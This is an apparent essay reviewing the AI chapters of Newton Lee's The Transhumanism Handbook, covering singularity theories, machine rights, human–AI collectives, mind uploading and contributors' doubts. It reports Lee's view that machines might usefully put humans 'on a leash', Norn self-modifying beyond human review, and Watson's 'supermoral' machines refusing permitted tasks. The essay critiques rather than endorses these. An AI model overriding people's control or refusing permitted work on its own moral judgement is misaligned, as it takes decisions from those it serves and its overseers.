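# Superintelligence and the Singularity in Newton Lee's The Transhumanism Handbook

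## The handbook and its editor's view of AI

*The Transhumanism Handbook* collects 66 chapters by more than 70 contributors on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The computer scientist Newton Lee edited it, and Springer published it in July 2019. The biologist Julian Huxley, the first head of UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. In a passage that the California Transhumanist Party quotes on its website, he wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Transhumanists later founded their own organisations, including the Extropy Institute, which held conferences between 1994 and 2004 where people discussed AI, copying minds into computers and longer life. The handbook covers much the same mixture of topics.

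Springer says in its description of the book that the handbook "explains and demystifies artificial general intelligence and superintelligence", which is the aim of the chapters on AI. It also presents transhumanism as the "existential solution to the long-term survival of the human race". This is the language of the transhumanist movement. Most of the contributors belong to it, although a few, such as the physicist Scott Hawley, are more doubtful.

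The handbook came out in 2019, when the most celebrated AI systems played board games, recognised images or answered quiz questions. The public took up chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting text, only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The contributors therefore had no widely used general-purpose AI against which to check their forecasts.

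Lee arranged the chapters in eight parts:

| Part | Subject | Chapters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brave new world of transhumanism | 1–5 |
| 2 | Artificial intelligence, machine learning and superintelligence | 6–15 |
| 3 | Super longevity and rejuvenation | 16–27 |
| 4 | Biohacking and mental health | 28–32 |
| 5 | Blockchain and cryptocurrency | 33–35 |
| 6 | Art, literature and films | 36–40 |
| 7 | Society and ethics | 41–56 |
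| 8 | Philosophy and religion | 57–66 |

The part on AI has ten chapters, fewer than the parts on longevity or on society and ethics. Lee wrote the first, chapter 6. David Kelley follows with a theory of equal moral standing for machine minds, and Kyrtin Atreides has two chapters on collectives of people and AI. Rob Lubow writes about conversational AI, Nell Watson about humanising machines, Nicole Shadowen about ethics and bias in machine learning, and Mariana Todorova about the ethics of AI. Hawley writes about AI in public service, and Julia Mossbridge's "Hacking the Human Problem" is the last chapter. The singularity may also come up in Part 1, where José Luis Cordeiro (chapter 3) covers the move from humanism to transhumanism, Kate Levchuk (chapter 4) the third millennium, and Gennady Stolyarov (chapter 5) the United States Transhumanist Party.

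The Romanian journal *NOEMA* ran two short reviews of the handbook in 2022. Bazac (2022), in *Newton Lee (ed.): The Transhumanism Handbook*, accepts that science now lets people aspire to longer, healthier and more capable lives, and asks what the drawbacks are and what limits should follow from them. Trăuşan-Matu (2022) reviewed the book under the same title in the journal's next issue.

### Four terms

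Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Lee uses the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which is a mind "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. A program that can beat every human at chess but do nothing else meets neither definition, because both require breadth.

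The technological singularity is a point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast or so deeply that no one can predict what comes after. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* gives the usual timetable, in which a long era of narrow AI inferior to people is followed by a short era of AGI that matches them, and then by an era of superintelligence. Some writers identify the arrival of superintelligence with the singularity.

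Mind uploading, also known as whole brain emulation, would put a human mind into a computer. Researchers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then write and run software that reproduces how those parts interact. Supporters expect the copy to think and remember as the original did. Philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be the same person.

Uploading is part of a larger hope that people will merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, found that writers use the word "singularity" for two very different futures, one in which software surpasses people and perhaps endangers them, and another in which our descendants amplify their own intelligence and leave disease, ageing and hunger behind. Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate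 on the failure to distinguish the two. The risk of confusion is high in a book by transhumanists, because evidence that machines are improving quickly can look like evidence that people will share in the improvement.

### Three schools of thought about the singularity

There is also disagreement about how a singularity would come about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports, sorted the ideas into schools on the institute's blog. Yudkowsky (2007) gives each school a modest core claim and a strong claim. In their strong forms they predict the following:

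- **Accelerating change**, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil: technology feeds on itself and advances along smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can say with fair precision when AI will arrive.
- **Event horizon**, the school of the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge: technology will soon produce minds smarter than ours, and nobody can foresee what follows, because predicting such a mind would take an equal one.
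- **Intelligence explosion**, the school of the statistician I. J. Good and of Yudkowsky himself: minds smarter than ours will design smarter ones still, and the loop will run rapidly up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky compares the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of similar size, which lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is 0.9, the series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten improvements in all, and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, every round is larger than the last, and the fiftieth round after the first improvement brings about 117. Much depends on whether *k* stays above one after the easy improvements run out. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that it does, for long enough to reach superintelligence, but the 2007 essay contains no measurement of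 *k*.

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Vinge's school holds that nobody can make such a forecast. If Good and Yudkowsky are right, the forecast underestimates the pace of progress, which would speed up once machines did the designing.

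Eden puts more weight on what the accounts share, and finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in all the careful ones. But some well-informed people accept only part of this. Eden's own example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who expects acceleration and superintelligence but sees no special break in history, only one more step in a very long growth of complexity.

### Newton Lee

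Lee came to the subject as a programmer. According to The Portobello Bookshop's *Newton Lee Editor & Author*, he designed an expert system on drug interactions at Virginia Tech, developed another for counterterrorism at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and created the first commercial AI tool at AT&T's Bell Labs. An expert system is an older kind of AI that applies rules supplied by human specialists. Lee later worked as a producer at Disney, edited the magazine *Computers in Entertainment* for fifteen years, and wrote books on technology and society, including *Facebook Nation*, *Counterterrorism and Cybersecurity* and *Google It*.

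Lee's politics are closely tied to the handbook. Lee advised the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan's 2016 US presidential campaign and, according to the profile site IAmTranshuman, identifies as a Christian transhumanist. Lee is also the founding chairman of the California Transhumanist Party, which first met in January 2018. The party takes its economic platform from Equalism, a theory by Inessa and Newton Lee that Inessa Lee presents in the handbook's last chapter. The current version on the party's website calls for AI to manage a centrally planned economy, for the full automation of labour and for "replacing governments with supercomputers". It also calls for more digital democracy, but its eight short points don't specify what voters would still decide once supercomputers governed.

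Chapter 1 of the handbook shares its title with a slide presentation by Lee, *Brave New World of Transhumanism*. In the slides, Lee imagines a future society where humanoid robots with AGI live alongside ordinary humans ("and the Amish"), genetically enhanced humans, designer babies, cyborgs and "uploaded minds living in the cloud". The slides also list reducing existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of the human species, among the party's core ideals. Lee illustrates these risks with an asteroid that has a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting Earth in 2135.

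### Lee's case for embracing AI

Lee opens chapter 6, "Beauty Is in the A.I. of the Beholder", with a quotation from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind. Hassabis argues that the world needs an exponential improvement in either human behaviour, with less selfishness and short-term thinking and more generosity and collaboration, or technology. Looking at geopolitics, he does not expect behaviour to improve that much any time soon, and he concludes, "That's why we need a quantum leap in technology like AI."

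This reasoning is incomplete, because the same selfish and short-sighted people would own the new technology and choose its uses. A leap in AI could therefore make their conduct more harmful. The argument works only if AI either makes people behave better or takes some decisions away from them.

Lee had already welcomed machines that take decisions away from humans two years earlier, in *AlphaGo's China showdown*, a May 2017 article for the South China Morning Post. Lee cites this article first in chapter 6 and opens the chapter with almost the same line as in the article, that to err is now artificially intelligent as well as human. The line refers to a chess game in which Garry Kasparov wrote of sensing "a new kind of intelligence" when IBM's Deep Blue offered up a pawn. According to Lee, one of the machine's engineers later revealed that the move was a bug. Lee places the game in the match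 of May 1997, but the chapter's reference list dates Kasparov's essay to March 1996, so Lee seems to have conflated two matches.

The article's main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. DeepMind trained it on 30 million board positions from 160,000 human games and then had it play itself millions of times. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee Sedol had said that robots would never understand the beauty of the game as humans do. Newton Lee thinks this is probably right, at least for now, but asks whether it matters. A self-driving car may never enjoy driving, but it can still avoid accidents and ease traffic jams. A program may also be able to create beauty without feeling it, since the European champion Fan Hui called one of AlphaGo's moves against Lee Sedol "so beautiful".

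This point is sound as far as performance goes, since a machine can do a task well whether or not it experiences anything. The step from there to superintelligence is weaker. Lee adds the examples of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, a Microsoft image-recognition system, and Helium, a program that takes minutes or hours to revise code that takes human experts months. Lee then concludes that it was "inevitable" that AI would surpass human intelligence. Each of these programs surpassed people at a particular kind of task, but the definition Lee takes from Bostrom in the next sentence requires superiority in practically every field. The article gives no argument for how AI gets from one to the other, and no dates.

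Lee recognizes that cleverness may not be enough. The Turing test, as Lee describes it, counts a machine as intelligent if it can trick people into thinking it is human. Lee would replace it with a "King Solomon challenge" that also tests for wisdom. In the biblical story, two women claim the same child, and Solomon orders it cut in half. One woman would rather give the child up than see it die, which shows that she should have it. Lee concludes that the caring woman was the best mother, whatever a DNA test might have found. The idea is attractive, but Lee does not explain how to run or score such a test.

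That omission matters when Lee turns to the people who fear AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that a full AI could redesign itself ever faster and supersede humanity. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned that humans would probably not remain in charge of anything more intelligent than themselves. Lee calls such fears greatly exaggerated, but then largely accepts Musk's prediction: "perhaps humanity would be better off if humans were not in charge". Lee points out that humans created nuclear weapons, global warming and pollution, and that the universe never elected them to lead. Lee compares an intelligent machine to a good doctor. In Lee's view, it would at best supply the finest teachers, judges and rescuers, and at worst put people "on a leash" to stop them from hurting one another and wrecking the planet.

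Lee has a fair point about the human record, but Lee's worst case assumes that the AI still means well. A machine that restrains people for their own protection already cares about them, and the dispute is over whether a superintelligence would care. Lee mocks the murderous Skynet of the *Terminator* films, but Eden found that serious writers on the risk also reject that scenario and fear an AI that is indifferent to people. Lee doesn't answer Hawking's point about self-redesign. Lee also doesn't fit well into any of Yudkowsky's schools. The article contains no curve with dates and no feedback loop of Lee's own, and Lee describes what superintelligent machines would do for people with more confidence than Vinge's school would allow.

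Lee closes the article with Bostrom's remark that "it would be a huge tragedy if machine superintelligence were never developed". By 2019 Lee had gathered more material on both sides. The reference list of chapter 6 has about eighty entries, most of them news reports. Besides AlphaGo and the warnings of Hawking and Musk, it covers a pledge against autonomous weapons, the AI principles of Google and Microsoft, and "Norman", an AI that researchers at MIT presented as a psychopath. Several entries are about people and computers working together, from J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" to Foldit, a video game about the structure of proteins. Lee also uses Foldit in the slides as an example of human–machine symbiosis. By Lee's account, players needed less than ten days to solve a problem about an AIDS-causing virus that had stumped scientists for fifteen years. The theorists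 of the singularity are almost absent from the list. Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky have no entry, and Bostrom has one, for a 1998 paper on how soon superintelligence might arrive, but not for *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on its dangers.

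## Equal rights for machines, human–AI collectives and uploaded minds

Lee expects intelligent machines to look after people. In chapter 7, David Kelley asks what people would owe to the machines. Kelley works with AGI Laboratory, which has been trying to build new kinds of AI since 2016. He argues that every mind with the potential for full self-understanding and feeling has equal moral standing, and he calls this the Sapient and Sentient Intelligence Value Argument, or SSIVA.

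### Kelley's argument for equal standing

Kelley sets out the argument in the opening pages of the chapter:

1. Nothing has value unless some intelligence values it.
2. Intelligence therefore matters more than anything else, whether it runs on neurons or on chips.
3. Every mind above a certain threshold therefore has the same moral standing.
4. People therefore have a duty to create greater minds.

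Many philosophers would accept that value needs a valuer. A diamond that no mind will ever know of is good for nobody. But something can be necessary for value without being the most valuable thing. Nobody could enjoy a concert without oxygen, yet the oxygen isn't worth more than the music. Minds also value other things above themselves, as people do when they die for a country or a faith.

Kelley could repair the inference by adding the premise that minds are the source of value, whereas oxygen is only one of its conditions. On a similar view, Immanuel Kant held that beings who can set their own goals have a dignity that has no equivalent. The repaired argument is probably the best version, and it gives no reason to favour neurons over chips. But it supports a different threshold from Kelley's. A mouse in a trap has no theory of itself, but its pain is bad for the mouse. If value comes from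 creatures to whom things matter, mice are among its sources, and a threshold near the human level leaves them out.

The numbers come from a scale of 0 to 133 that Harry Porter devised to rate consciousness in AI. An assessor answers 45 questions about a mind, and an answer of 3 means "human". A typical human therefore gets 135 points, which Porter multiplies by 100/135 to give a score of 100. A machine with 4 points on every question would score 133. Under SSIVA, a machine with the potential for 100 has the same rights as one that scores 133. This equality is the most attractive part of the theory, because the cleverest minds get no extra claim over the rest.

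Near the line, however, small differences matter too much. Scoring one point less on a single question lowers the total by 0.74 of a point on the scale, so a machine could fall from 100 to 99.3 and lose its equal standing. The total also doesn't show how a mind's points are spread across the questions. A machine with 4 points on thirty questions and 1 point on the other fifteen also scores 100, even though it barely has fifteen of the features. Porter himself treats consciousness as a set of separate attributes and offers his definition as one among many.

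Kelley counts potential as well as present ability, which protects infants but may also protect much else. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article on the California Law Review's website, draws a parallel with embryos, suggesting that if the potential to become a person is enough for an embryo, the same logic covers an AI that people expect to develop human traits. Engineers can also keep upgrading software, so a machine that scores 20 today might later reach 100. Kelley therefore needs a rule for when an upgrade fulfils a machine's own potential and when it creates a different machine.

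Assessors may also be unable to answer the questions. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects that society will have to decide how to treat AI systems before it has adequate grounds to do so. If the systems are conscious, they will deserve rights. If they are "as experientially blank as toasters", giving them rights may sacrifice real human interests for nothing. A sharp threshold makes both mistakes more serious, because a small error in the score changes a machine's standing completely.

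The duty to create greater minds fits badly with the rest of the theory. If a mind at 133 has no more moral standing than a mind at 100, engineers add no moral standing to the world by building the greater one instead of the lesser. Kelley could add that more intelligence means more value, but then it is hard to see why the extra value should stop counting at the threshold.

### Bryson's case against machine persons

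The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should not build AI to which they would have obligations. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), she writes that nobody can simply discover what moral status AI deserves, because people design both the machines and the ethical rules. They must therefore also ask what kind of machine they ought to build.

Bryson worries mainly about responsibility. If a dog or a car kills a child, the owner may well be guilty of negligence or manslaughter, though not murder. If a robot had moral standing of its own, its makers and operators could blame it instead, and citizens might blame a robot for needless deaths in a war when a politician was at fault. On the machine's welfare, Bryson argues that designers can leave out the fear of extinction and the longing for status that evolution gave to social animals, so they need not settle whether machines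 have feelings. She thinks this policy would not harm the machines unless we believe in rights of the "unbuilt". Kelley's duty to create greater minds comes close to such a right.

In 2016 she allowed that AI might one day meet current requirements for moral standing, but in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (Bryson, 2026) she writes that it is impossible to build an artefact that is a human's peer. She asserts this in a short letter and refers readers to longer papers for the reasoning. Her practical point, which is easier to assess, is that anything a company can manufacture and copy quickly would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital". If machines above Kelley's threshold could vote, a company could copy one of them a million times and gain a million votes, because every copy would score the same as the original.

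Bryson's advice not to build machines that can suffer would be less useful if a laboratory built one anyway. It doesn't cover how people should treat such a machine, which SSIVA at least does.

Some lawmakers have sided with Bryson. Idaho was the first American state to bar personhood for AI, and Utah followed in 2024. By contrast, the European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Lawmakers can also take a position between Kelley's full equality and Bryson's refusal by granting only some of the rights and duties that make up legal personhood. New Zealand, for example, made the Whanganui River a legal person mainly so that nobody could own it.

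### Atreides's collectives and the Uplift project

Kyrtin Atreides, also of AGI Laboratory, hopes to join people and machines in one thinking system. In a mediated artificial superintelligence, or mASI, many people and an AI work as a collective. The AI starts from a "seed" of mostly text and links what it learns in a network of ideas. People audit its thinking and add information and emotional reactions, which influence its conclusions. In The Entropy Podcast's *Reimagining Intelligence The Future of AGI with Kyrtin Atreides*, Atreides explains that groups usually become more intelligent when different perspectives reduce their biases.

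Statistics support this up to a point. If 100 people estimate a quantity, each with a typical error of 10, and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 1. The error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the group's size. But averaging does not reduce a bias that all 100 people share, so a mASI would need people who think differently.

The handbook's promises go much further. In the abstract of chapter 8, *Choices in a Mediated Artificial Super Intelligence Assisted World*, Atreides (2019) says that any individual could make decisions with more clarity than a Zen monk and more wisdom than any philosopher. Humanity would change from a "soup of greedy individual organisms" into specialised and cooperative "meta-organisms". In the abstract of chapter 9, *The Upward Spiral of Inspiration in a mASI Assisted World*, Atreides (2019) describes a feedback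 loop in which one source of inspiration strengthens many others, people become healthier, society becomes more ethical, and an end to war and climate change comes within reach "in the coming years".

Wiser advice would help where people act from ignorance or confusion, but wars and climate change also come from conflicts of interest. A government may know how much carbon its country should cut and still prefer that its neighbours do the cutting. Besides giving good advice, a mASI would therefore have to change what people want or get them to keep their agreements. Atreides expects a more ethical society, but that is the hardest part of the forecast to support.

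AGI Laboratory tested the idea in a system called Uplift, which ran from mid-2019 to January 2022. The lab says Uplift's last milestone was a 13-page report of policy advice for a small country, which covered more than half a dozen fields and cited sources. Atreides told The Entropy Podcast that Uplift met many of the middling definitions of AGI and that nobody breached it in two and a half years of public use. He says he once tried to reverse its conclusions by manipulating the group feedback, but the conclusions held and a stray thought appeared, "I see what you did there." He concedes that Uplift ran slowly, could not expand its computing resources as needed, and was good for research but not for commercial use.

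All of this comes from the builders, including the boldest claim, that average people who used a mASI outperformed a trained team of highly intelligent people. A promoter of Uplift based that claim on preliminary studies by Kelley. Mind Matters' *Can Uplift, a "Hive Mind" Chatbot, Solve Your Business Problems?* (2021) put the promoter's claims to Eric Holloway, who called the system "Soylent AI", after the film *Soylent Green*, because the AI is really made of people. A person who reviews the prompts can steer the program to the right part of its knowledge and perhaps tweak the answer. Mind Matters exists partly to defend the idea that humans are exceptional, so its doubts are unsurprising, but Holloway's objection doesn't depend on that idea.

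The objection undermines any claim that good answers show the machine is intelligent. It doesn't count against the collective itself, since Atreides is open about the human part in it. A fair test would give the same problems to the people alone, the software alone, and both together.

Norn, the successor to Uplift, may need its human members less. Atreides wants it to run in real time and improve its own code. Each system would start from a different human philosophy or culture, and the systems would hold one another accountable. People would still work with them, but could hardly review every thought at that speed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests a similar shift towards machines. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the book, lists better organisations among several plausible paths to superintelligence, but adds that most of these paths probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually.

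### Brain implants

Several later chapters of the handbook discuss merging with machines and uploading minds. Swan writes about "cloudminds" (chapter 33), Armstrong about Jethro Knights, the hero of Zoltan Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager* (chapter 38), and Jorge about "Digital Eternity" (chapter 47). The most direct way to merge would be to wire a brain to a computer, giving a person the machine's perfect recall and fast arithmetic.

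Bostrom doubts that this will produce superintelligence. A long extract from his second chapter appears in the discussion of *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He cites medical risks, including infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and memory. A severely disabled person may accept these risks, but a healthy volunteer would want a very large benefit. Bostrom also thinks enhancement is much harder than therapy.

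His deeper objection is that an implant with a faster data connection would add little unless the rest of the brain could also think faster. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex specialises in making sense of them. To benefit from more data, engineers would have to replace or upgrade almost the whole brain, and anyone who could do that could build human-level AI without the surgery.

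One commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* replies that the bottleneck is output, because people can send only a few bits a second by speech or typing. An implant that read thoughts directly could speed up joint work with a computer long before anyone could rebuild a brain. This is a good argument that implants would be useful, but it gives less support to the transhumanist hope, because the computer would still be the part that kept improving. The same commenter expects the hybrid to become mostly machine eventually.

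Brain implants are still a form of therapy. Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first device into a human volunteer in January 2024. By September 2025, twelve people had one. All of them had severe paralysis and used the implant to control computers and other devices by thought. The implants help them by restoring abilities that most people already have.

### Whose mind goes first?

Uploading would avoid the limits of the living brain. Atreides's team accidentally produced a very weak version of an upload when they included many of Kelley's writings in Uplift's seed and the system picked up his quirks. Atreides plans a similar "digital weak proxy" of himself. Such a proxy imitates a person's writing, whereas an upload would reproduce how the person's brain works.

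Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, consider it inevitable that an upload would become superintelligent, since it would have perfect memory and could do in a fraction of a second what takes people hours. They compare choosing the first person to upload to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who is compassionate, content with life and not much interested in power. They exclude violent criminals, people with brain injuries or certain psychiatric diagnoses, and the research team and its relatives. Applicants would take personality tests, and the finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed. If possible, the project would upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one upload went wrong.

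Careful selection is surely better than none, but Feygin and colleagues also assume that the upload's experiences will keep shaping it. A person who is kind among equals may not stay kind after becoming faster than everyone else and able to copy themselves at will. No personality test could check for this, because no human has ever been in that position.

They also offer the volunteer "a form of immortality", yet plan to care for that person for life after the procedure. If the original person is still there to need care, the copy is what lives on. The volunteer would lose all privacy, and everyone in the volunteer's memories would lose some. Feygin and colleagues ask whether the upload would have to honour a contract that only the original signed, and whether researchers could ethically shut it down if it stopped working. Under SSIVA the second question looks simple, since a faithful copy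 of a typical human would score 100 and have full standing from the start. The case is much harder for Bryson, because designers can't leave fear and ambition out of a mind they copy whole.

Bostrom worries about what researchers might build before they complete an emulation. *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* explains that an incomplete emulation could lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's design without copying any particular person. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom calls this path undesirable because it could succeed before its builders fully understood what they were building. Choosing a kind volunteer would not make such a machine safe, because it would not have the volunteer's character.

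Others hope that emulation could make AI safer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, another LessWrong post, examines the idea that uploads could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking during a critical period. Uploads would have to arrive before superintelligent AI, or soon after it, for this to work.

### How close brain emulation is

An emulation needs a connectome, which is a complete map of a brain's neurons and their connections. By 2025 researchers had finished such maps only for very small brains:

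| Animal | Neurons | Progress on the map by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brains scanned, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Several complete adult brains |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Part of the visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | No whole-brain map |

The cost of mapping neurons is falling fast. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts it at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects a fall towards $1 by 2030. Its budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one work out at about $14 per mouse neuron and $1.16 per human neuron. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a much higher estimate for the mouse from a 2023 Wellcome Trust report. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years.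 Correcting the automated neuron tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. An affordable human map therefore depends largely on software that can make these corrections.

A map also doesn't show what the neurons do. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers can now record from tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times more than 25 years ago. A million neurons is less than 2% of those in a mouse's brain, and researchers have much less data on the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond.

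*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* finds the same gap in simulations. The 12 landmark simulations it compares model connections well but have had few checks against behaviour. The Allen Institute describes a simulation of a mouse's cortex that reproduces the branches of individual neurons and the signals between them. One of its makers, Yamazaki, calls it "only the first step". Feygin and colleagues count a program as an emulation only if it behaves identically to the original brain, and nobody has yet shown that for a mouse or a person.

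## The contributors who doubt or warn

Even a complete emulation of a brain might not be a person. Scott Hawley, a physicist at Belmont University, writes in chapter 14 that it is not obvious to him that simulating human thought is the same as creating humans "in silicon". He leaves the question open because his main subject is the hope that intelligent machines will govern people better than people govern themselves.

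### Hawley's computer council

Hawley (2019) opens *Theopolis Monk* with the television series *Buck Rogers in the 25th Century*, whose hero wakes after five hundred years in a society ruled by a Computer Council. Earlier AIs programmed the council's members, and people put the council in charge of the environment after nearly ruining it themselves. The chapter takes its title from one member, Dr Theopolis. Hawley likes the story's optimism, which he contrasts with the dystopias of recent science fiction, but he sees several obstacles to its coming true.

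One concern is that people might not understand any machines that ruled them. A machine-learning system stores what it learns as large sets of numbers, which researchers call its internal representations. In a language program these can group words by meaning, but in a program that works on sound they often match nothing that a person would recognise. Hawley also argues that a system's memory limits how complex its representations can be, so a machine with more storage than a brain could use some that no human can grasp.

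The evidence from sound is better than the argument from memory. A library holds more than any brain does, yet people still understand its books one at a time. Hawley himself describes networks with about a million adjustable numbers as obscure, even though a brain has far more neurons than that. The difficulty of understanding a system seems to depend more on the form of its representations than on their quantity.

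Partial explanations may still help. A bank could tell a customer that its program refused her loan because she earned £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. Hawley thinks this gives a little guidance but would be hard to do for systems with many inputs.

### Problems that intelligence may not solve

Hawley's central argument is that people who expect AI to fix society's troubles are "probably wrong" to assume that the troubles come from too little intelligence or data. He quotes Gus Speth, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme, who once expected thirty years of good science to deal with climate change and the loss of species. Speth came to believe that the real problems were selfishness, greed and apathy, which scientists do not know how to cure. Hassabis blames much the same vices in the quotation that opens chapter 6, but concludes that better technology must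 make up for them.

Hawley also discusses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to cut pollution. If both cut, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cuts, it gets 0 and the polluter gets 4. Each country does better by polluting, whatever the other does, so both pollute and get 1 point each instead of 3.

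An AI that worked this out faster would not improve the result. It might propose a treaty that fines a polluter 2 points, which would make cutting pollution the better choice for both countries. But they would still have to sign and enforce the treaty, and Hawley thinks machines cannot do that kind of political work for us.

But technology sometimes reduces conflict. If clean power becomes cheaper than coal, even a selfish government has a reason to buy it. Hawley accepts that AI could make industry more efficient and climate models more accurate. His argument is strongest where people want different things, and weaker where they share a goal but find it too expensive.

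Hawley then compares the hope for AI saviours to religious hope. Christians, he writes, can at least point to historical events, philosophical arguments and personal experience that they regard as evidence, and their scriptures describe the character of the saviour they trust. He says believers in a saving AI have only a vague idea of what it would be like. He compares them to the president in the film comedy *Idiocracy*, who plans to find the man with the highest IQ and let him fix everything. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that intelligence guarantees good government. It is weaker against a specific forecast, such as that AI will find a new drug, because researchers can test the drug.

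### Can people hand over their decisions?

Hawley concludes that AI will remain a tool and that "abdicating to machines is essentially impossible". This doesn't follow, and some of his own examples count against it. He reports that many stock trades are fully automatic and that the firms involved agree to be legally bound by their algorithms' decisions. He mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms ran out of control, and quotes the organisers of an AI safety conference, who warn that familiar kinds of oversight fail when an algorithm acts much faster than people can react.

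A person can be responsible for something without controlling it. Parents who leave a child with a careless babysitter are to blame for that choice, but they do not control what happens that evening. Hawley might reply that the firms are still responsible, and he agrees with Bryson that the law should treat them that way, but that would not show that they are in control.

Hawley also argues that a purely technical solution to politics contradicts itself, since people must design and oversee the machines. But this shows only that people must take part at the beginning. Voters can elect a ruler who abolishes elections, and in *Buck Rogers* the machines program their successors. He also writes that humans will remain the decision-makers, "as they should be", but this advice would be unnecessary if the alternative were impossible. His evidence supports the more modest conclusion that people who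 delegate a decision to a machine have made a political choice and remain responsible for it.

### Present harms

Much of the chapter is about what people already do with AI. Hawley quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who complained in June 2018 that excitement about AGI had "partly hijacked" the discussion of AI ethics. Ng wanted to "cut out the AGI nonsense" and talk about lost jobs, discrimination, inequality and damage to democracy. Hawley also quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who thinks too few people worry about "what power will do with AI".

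Hawley gives the example of the Nazis, who used punch-card machines to label and track people they considered undesirable. Modern systems could do the same faster and more accurately. Similar technology can also do good. Spotlight, a program that looks for patterns of sex trafficking, reportedly helped find 6,000 victims in twelve months. Hawley does not conclude that such tools are neutral, because surveillance takes away some of people's privacy whoever does it.

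Near the end, however, Hawley takes up the political scientist Allan Dafoe's idea of "transformative AI", meaning advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, whether or not it is conscious. Hawley expects it to show forms of superintelligence in several fields and grants that it could become an existential threat. This weakens the complaint he quotes from Ng, because work on the threat isn't a distraction by science fiction if a system can endanger humanity without being sentient like the machines in films. Hawley says the threat requires planning for both safety and governance.

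Bias is one of the harms on Ng's list. Hawley traces it mainly to the data and writes that machine learning "automates bad statistics". In chapter 12, *Ethics and Bias in Machine Learning*, Nicole Shadowen (2019) looks at the algorithms as well as the data. Shadowen writes in the abstract that bias is outpacing the growing field of machine ethics and has no single solution, because the right one depends on the context. The chapter's reference list includes the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend.

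One fairness rule may not be enough. In a hypothetical case, two groups each contain 100 defendants, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. In each group, a program catches 80% of the reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. It flags 50 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in group B, 4 of them wrongly. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but the program wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people in group A and only 5% of those in group B. Unless its predictions become perfect, somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more. This supports Hawley's view that technical solutions contain political choices.

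### Better machines and sinful people

Nell Watson, who wrote chapter 11, also wrote an essay with almost the same title, *Humanising Machines*. In it, Watson argues that intelligent machines need morals of their own, especially while humanity is so divided. That division also makes it harder to give machines morals, since people would disagree about which ones they should have.

Watson, in *The Supermoral Singularity*, considers "supermoral" machines, whose moral thinking has moved beyond ours, a bigger problem than amoral ones. Society already has ways to catch people who fall below its norms, and it could use similar safeguards against amoral machines. Supermoral machines would be much harder to detect. If a machine refused to help anyone raise animals for meat, some people would call this moral progress and others a malfunction, and they would have no agreed test to settle the matter.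 Lee's machines that restrain people for their own good would raise the same difficulty.

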